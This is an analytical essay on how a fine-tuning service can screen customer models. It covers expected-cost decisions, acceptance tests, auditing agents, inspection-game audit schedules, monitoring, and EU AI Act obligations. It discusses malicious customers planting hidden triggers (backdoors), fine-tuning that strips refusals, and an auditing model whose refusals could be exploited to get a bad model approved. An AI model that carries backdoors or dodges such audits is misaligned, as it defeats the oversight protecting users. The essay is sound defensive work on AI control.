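Refusing a flagged job can be justified even if the job has only a 5% chance of being malicious. There are about 18 innocent jobs for each malicious one among the flags, so refusing them all would make sense if serving a malicious job cost more than 18 times as much as refusing an innocent one. At $200,000 and $10,000 respectively, the ratio is 20, which is high enough. However, the provider would turn away 999 honest customers to stop 56 attacks, and it has better options.

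### Serve, limit, hold or refuse

The provider can also serve a model with limits or hold it for human review. Limits might include a cap on daily requests, access for verified users only, and a filter that blocks suspicious answers. Suppose that limits prevent three quarters of the harm from a bad model and cost an honest customer $200. A review costs $1,000, and the reviewer clears one bad model in ten and refuses one good model in 20. The expected costs are then:

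| Action | Expected cost | Unflagged job (π = 0.04%) | Flagged job (π = 5.3%) | Even chance (π = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | $200,000π | $89 | $10,700 | $100,000 |
| Serve with limits | $200 + $49,800π | $222 | $2,900 | $25,100 |
| Hold for review | $1,500 + $19,500π | $1,509 | $2,500 | $11,250 |
| Refuse | $10,000(1 − π) | $9,996 | $9,500 | $5,000 |

With these costs, the provider should serve a model freely when π is below 0.13%, serve it with limits between 0.13% and 4.3%, hold it for review between 4.3% and 29%, and refuse it above 29%. Limits suit a model that might have an ordinary weakness the tests missed, but they work less well against a malicious customer, who already has access. Review is worthwhile only if the reviewer can learn something the tests didn't show, for example by asking the customer what an odd pattern in the training file is for.

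The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a similar step. *EU's general purpose AI code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, lists phased access among the code's examples of safety measures. A developer starts with registered users and widens access after successful monitoring.

### A complete procedure

A hypothetical provider with 100,000 jobs a year could combine these methods as follows.

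1. **Data screening.** The customer proves its identity and declares the model's use. A language model reads the whole training file. Clearly prohibited material stops the job, and suspicious patterns send it to an audit.
2. **Acceptance test.** The fine-tuned model answers 2,560 new prompts once each, with the customer's system prompt and sampling settings. About 95% of the prompts resemble the customer's expected traffic and 5% are harmful requests. A grader flags possible failures, and people read every flagged answer.
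3. **Audit.** An auditing agent investigates riskier jobs, such as those with suspicious files, new customers or uses in health and finance. It also investigates 5% of the remaining jobs, chosen at random.
4. **Human review.** A person investigates every model that the agent flags and every model with a confirmed critical failure.
5. **Limited first service.** A filter checks the model's first 5,000 answers to users and blocks the ones it flags. If people confirm a critical failure, the provider withdraws the model and switches the customer back to the base model. Otherwise it lifts the limits and keeps checking a sample of answers.

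#### The test by severity class

The test applies a separate rule to each class of failure and stops as soon as a rule is broken. The error rates assume that the grader catches 90% of failures and that the people reviewing its flags make no mistakes.

| Class | Acceptable rate | Rejectable rate | Rule | Chance of stopping an acceptable model | Chance of passing a rejectable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
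| Critical | 0.0001% | 0.1% | Hold at the first failure | 0.2% | 10% |
| Major | 0.5% | 2% | Refuse at the 26th | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Minor | 3% | 6% | Refuse at the 101st | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The critical class determines the length of the test. A model can pass only after all 2,560 answers, because the last one might be its first critical failure. That many answers also let the provider judge major and minor failures very accurately without further testing. A model with a 2% major failure rate would reach its 26th confirmed failure after about 1,440 answers on average, so stopping early skips nearly half of its test.

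A critical failure rate of 0.1% is still too high for a model with many users. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% before release would take about 25,600 answers, and a grader with a 1% false positive rate would raise more than 250 false alarms per model. The limited first service provides some of the missing evidence with less effort. If its filter catches 80% of critical failures, a model that passed the test despite a 0.1% critical failure rate would have a 1.8% chance of giving its first 5,000 answers without the filter catching a failure.

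#### What it would cost

| Step | Average cost per job |
|---|---|
| Reading 5,000 training examples at a tenth of a cent each | $5.00 |
| Generating and grading 2,560 answers at the same price | $2.56 |
| People reading about 40 flagged answers at 50 cents each | $20.00 |
| Auditing 24,000 of the 100,000 jobs at $10 each | $2.40 |
| About 500 human reviews a year at $1,000 each | $5.00 |
| Checking the first 5,000 answers and reading about five flags | $7.50 |
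| Total | $42.46 |

The total cost is about a third of the $120 that Egler and colleagues paid on average to train a model. Nearly half of the total goes to reading flagged answers. Reading 4 million flagged answers a year, at one a minute, would take about 40 full-time people, so a better grader would save the provider more than a shorter test would.

#### Who gets through

Suppose that 100 of the jobs are malicious and produced models with a hidden trigger, 5,000 accidentally produced models with a 2% major failure rate, and the rest produced acceptable models. Suppose also that the riskier group contains 20,000 jobs, including 80 of the malicious ones, and that the agent performs as well as it did in the experiments.

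| Type of job | Number | Refused | Served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, with a hidden trigger | 100 | about 41 | about 59 |
| Damaged by accident | 5,000 | all but two or three | two or three |
| Acceptable | 94,900 | fewer than 60 | the rest |

The procedure stops almost all accidental damage but fewer than half of the hidden attacks. The acceptance test catches none of those attacks, because the calculation assumes that no test prompt contains a trigger. The agent would flag about 240 honest jobs, and reviewers would wrongly refuse about 12 of them.

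Auditing the other 76,000 jobs would stop about ten more attacks and prevent $1.9 million of harm, but the audits, reviews and wrongful refusals would cost about as much. The choice therefore depends on how well the provider can identify risky jobs. If the riskier group contained only 60 of the 100 malicious jobs, auditing everything would clearly be worth the money.

The favorable figures for accidental damage depend on how many failures the grader catches. If it caught only 66% of failures in these models, as could happen with an unusual writing style, about 350 of the 5,000 damaged models would pass instead of two or three. If the agent's false positive rate were 5.4%, near the top of the range consistent with the experiments, about 1,300 honest jobs would need review instead of 240.

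#### When the stages make the same mistakes

Multiplying error rates across stages is correct only if the stages fail independently. A model with a 0.1% critical failure rate has a 10% chance of passing the test and, once in service, a 1.8% chance of getting past the filter. If the two are independent, 0.18% of such models get past both. If the filter misses the same kinds of failure as the grader, the figure could be as high as 1.8%, but no higher, because a model has to get past both checks. This limit assumes that each error rate is correct by itself. Using a different model for the filter than for the grader would make shared mistakes less likely.

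Repeating an audit has the same problem. A single audit that could read the training file and question the models detected 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. If ten such audits were independent, at least one would flag about 90% of attacks, though false alarms would also multiply. Egler and colleagues' ten-audit version detected 50.7% at the same false positive rate. The comparison is rough because a second agent made the final decision in that version, but it suggests that the audits often miss the same attacks.

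Human reviewers can also repeat the agent's mistakes if they start from its conclusions. The provider could give some cases to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's report, and measure how often the two reviewers disagree. It would also need a rule for audits that the agent doesn't complete. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to process some of the dangerous or coded material. If a refusal prevents an audit from being completed, the provider should hold the model. Otherwise, an attacker could get a model approved by including training data that the agent refuses to process.

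### Random audits and inspection games

If the provider audited only riskier jobs, a customer who learned the rules could make a malicious job look low-risk. With random audits, an attacker risks being audited in any category of job.

Customers can change their behavior in response to a sampling plan, although a fine-tuned model's failure rate doesn't change. Ordinary hypothesis testing doesn't include an opponent who reacts this way, so game theorists study the problem as an inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes this as a model of an inspector who checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation that they may want to violate. Ideally, the inspections persuade them to comply.

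Suppose a malicious customer gains G if an attack succeeds and loses F if the provider catches it. The provider audits a share a of jobs, and an audit followed by a review catches an attack with probability d. On average the attack loses the customer money when

(1 − ad)G < adF, or equivalently ad > G / (G + F)

*Timely inspection and deterrence* uses the same criterion. It counts a violation as deterred when its expected gain is smaller than the gain from behaving legally.

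In the procedure above, d is about 51%, so auditing 5% of ordinary jobs catches about 2.5% of attacks among them. That deters a customer only if they would lose at least 39 times as much by getting caught as they would gain from the attack. A company with a valuable account and a reputation to protect might easily have that much to lose. Someone using a new account under a false name has almost nothing to lose, and no realistic audit rate would deter them. This is another reason for identity checks and deposits, and for auditing every new customer. Audits can't deter accidents, since the customer doesn't know anything is wrong.

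#### Why a visible quota fails

A provider might promise to audit two of each customer's next ten jobs. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyzed an inspector with m inspections to spread over n periods, facing an opponent who can see each inspection. In the basic version, where each player's gain is the other's loss, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability

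s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵐ [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] bᵐ⁻ⁱ

Here b is the penalty for a detected violation divided by the gain from a successful one. If the two are equal, b is 1, and the probability with two audits for ten jobs is 10/56, or about 18%. The inspector recalculates after each period. If three jobs remain and the inspector has used neither audit, the probability is 3/7, or about 43%.

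In von Stengel's model, the best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the inspector has already missed, which a provider wouldn't know. But once both audits are over, the opponent can violate freely. A fine-tuning provider can avoid this by making a separate random draw for every job, with no quota, and not telling customers which jobs it audited. Von Stengel also assumes that every inspection catches a violation in progress, but the auditing agent misses many.

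#### Why announcing the rate helps

A provider should keep the draws secret but can benefit from announcing the audit rate and committing to it. Without that commitment, if nobody attacks, audits find nothing and the provider is tempted to save money by cutting them, which makes attacks worthwhile again. Von Stengel found that if the inspector can commit to the random schedule, the opponent acts legally as long as inspections remain, and the inspector does better than without the commitment. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) argue in *Inspection games* that this kind of commitment, known as leadership, applies naturally to inspections.

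Customers have to believe the announcement, so the provider could have an outside assessor confirm each year how many random audits it ran. The audits would also help the provider estimate roughly how common attacks are among jobs that look safe. If 4,000 audits found nothing, the provider could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.15%, or 120 malicious jobs among the 80,000.

### Treating customers fairly

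When about 19 in 20 flagged customers are innocent, a provider should not treat a flag as an accusation. A refusal notice can describe what the model did without suggesting that the customer intended it. The auditing agent can help write that description, because it could explain many of the attacks it detected. A reviewer can also check a specific explanation much more easily than a score of 9 out of 10.

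Microsoft invites refused customers to resubmit, but its description of the process mentions no way to contest the result. Resubmitting doesn't help a customer whose model was wrongly refused, and it may lead them to remove useful training data to satisfy the grader.

In a real appeal, someone not involved in the refusal would reread the failed answers. If the grader had mislabeled them, the provider would correct the count and apply the original rule. If the labels were right but the customer thought the model had failed by chance, the provider could run a further test, as long as it counted toward the customer's error budget. The provider should publish how many refusals it reverses, since frequent reversals would show that its test fails too many good models.

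Appeals conflict with privacy because someone has to keep the evidence. Microsoft runs its evaluations in private workspaces for each customer, in the same geographical area as the customer's other resources. It keeps only the final verdict, so it would have no evidence to review on appeal. A provider could keep the failed prompts and answers encrypted for 30 days, then delete them unless the customer appeals. The model's answers can contain personal information from the training file, so they need the same protection as the file.

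An auditing agent raises a further privacy problem because it reads the customer's data. In Egler and colleagues' experiments, a model from Anthropic inspected data for models trained at OpenAI. A provider that did this with real medical consultations would send them to another company. It could avoid that by running the auditor on its own computers. It could also let human reviewers see only the examples the agent cites, with names removed.

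### Would monitoring be a better use of the money?

A critic could argue that the provider should skip most of this testing and monitor the model in use instead. Monitoring covers the prompts users actually send, including an attacker's trigger when the attacker uses it. In 2024, Stanford HAI advised policymakers to focus on overseeing downstream use, partly because no available safeguard could guarantee that customers would not make a model harmful. Egler and colleagues tried to stop adversarial models before release and left monitoring to future work, so their results don't show which approach is better.

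The hypothetical provider spends about $2.3 million a year on its acceptance test, including the time spent reading flags. If it dropped the test and instead withdrew each model after 26 confirmed major failures in use, the 5,000 accidentally damaged models would produce about 144,000 major failures before they were withdrawn. That total includes the one in ten that the monitor, like the grader, would miss. The test therefore costs about $16 for each major failure it prevents, which seems cheap if the failure is an unfair loan decision.

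The critic's case is stronger if the monitor blocks the answers it flags. Users would then see only the failures it missed, about 14,000 in total, and the test would cost about $156 for each failure it prevented. But a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would also block 1% of every customer's good answers, and each answer would have to wait for the check. The comparison also leaves out critical failures, and even one of those can be disastrous.

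Monitoring is clearly better at catching very rare failures, which a 2,560-prompt test will almost always miss. Testing is better at catching frequent failures, because it can find them before anyone is exposed. A provider with a reliable blocking filter could reasonably shorten its acceptance test, unless it lets customers download the weights, because it cannot monitor or withdraw the model after that.

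### What EU law asks

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, and for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. A company that fine-tunes a model could have duties under both.

#### When a customer becomes a model provider

The Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model, among other things, to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

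Almost no customer of a fine-tuning service would reach that threshold. For a model of a given size, training computation is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so if the original developer used ten trillion tokens, a customer would need more than three trillion. A file of 50,000 examples with 1,000 tokens each, used for three epochs, comes to 150 million tokens, or 0.0015% of the original amount. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that their duties then cover only the modification.

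The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of safety, since Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that would instead classify modifications by type, with minor fine-tuning counted as insubstantial and jailbreaking and related interventions as substantial. A regulator using that approach would need to know how the training changed the model, which an acceptance test tries to measure.

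#### Who modifies the model in a fine-tuning service

The Commission's guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment of whether the customer or the original provider counts as the modifier. Control over the weights may be an important factor in that assessment, and the guidelines give fine-tuning through an API as an example. In a service like OpenAI's, the provider trains the model and keeps the weights, so it could be the modifier even though the customer supplied the data.

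That could matter a great deal for the most advanced models. The Commission treats later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. For models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must assess and reduce those risks throughout that lifecycle. If customers' fine-tuned versions count as part of the lifecycle, the provider would have a legal reason to check them. The duty concerns risks large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole, so it would not necessarily require tests for minor faults, such as a booking assistant being rude. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

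The code of practice offers one way to meet these duties. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign it must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before deploying it. If the risks are unacceptable, the companies must first reduce them, for example by filtering training data or releasing the model in stages.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

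#### High-risk uses

A customer can have duties because of what its product does, even if it changed the model very little. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that draft Commission guidance treats a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk if employers rely mainly on its scores. The guidance also covers companies that market a system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses, so a customer can't avoid these duties just by leaving recruitment out of its marketing.

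The duties for such uses take effect on December 2, 2027, after a 2026 amendment postponed them. For AI used as a safety component in products under separate EU rules, the date is August 2, 2028. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that the system's provider will have to declare the accuracy users can expect, though the Act doesn't specify how to measure it. The paper argues that if the provider retrains the system, this figure should describe the whole training recipe, because a test of one set of weights is little evidence of how the next version will perform. For a booking assistant retrained monthly, that would mean training and testing several versions with different random seeds. For the small recipes in the paper, a full audit takes minutes to hours of computing.

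A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on these duties. Retraining counts as a substantial modification only if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. A company that plans to fine-tune its system every month can therefore describe those updates and their effect on performance in its technical documentation from the start.
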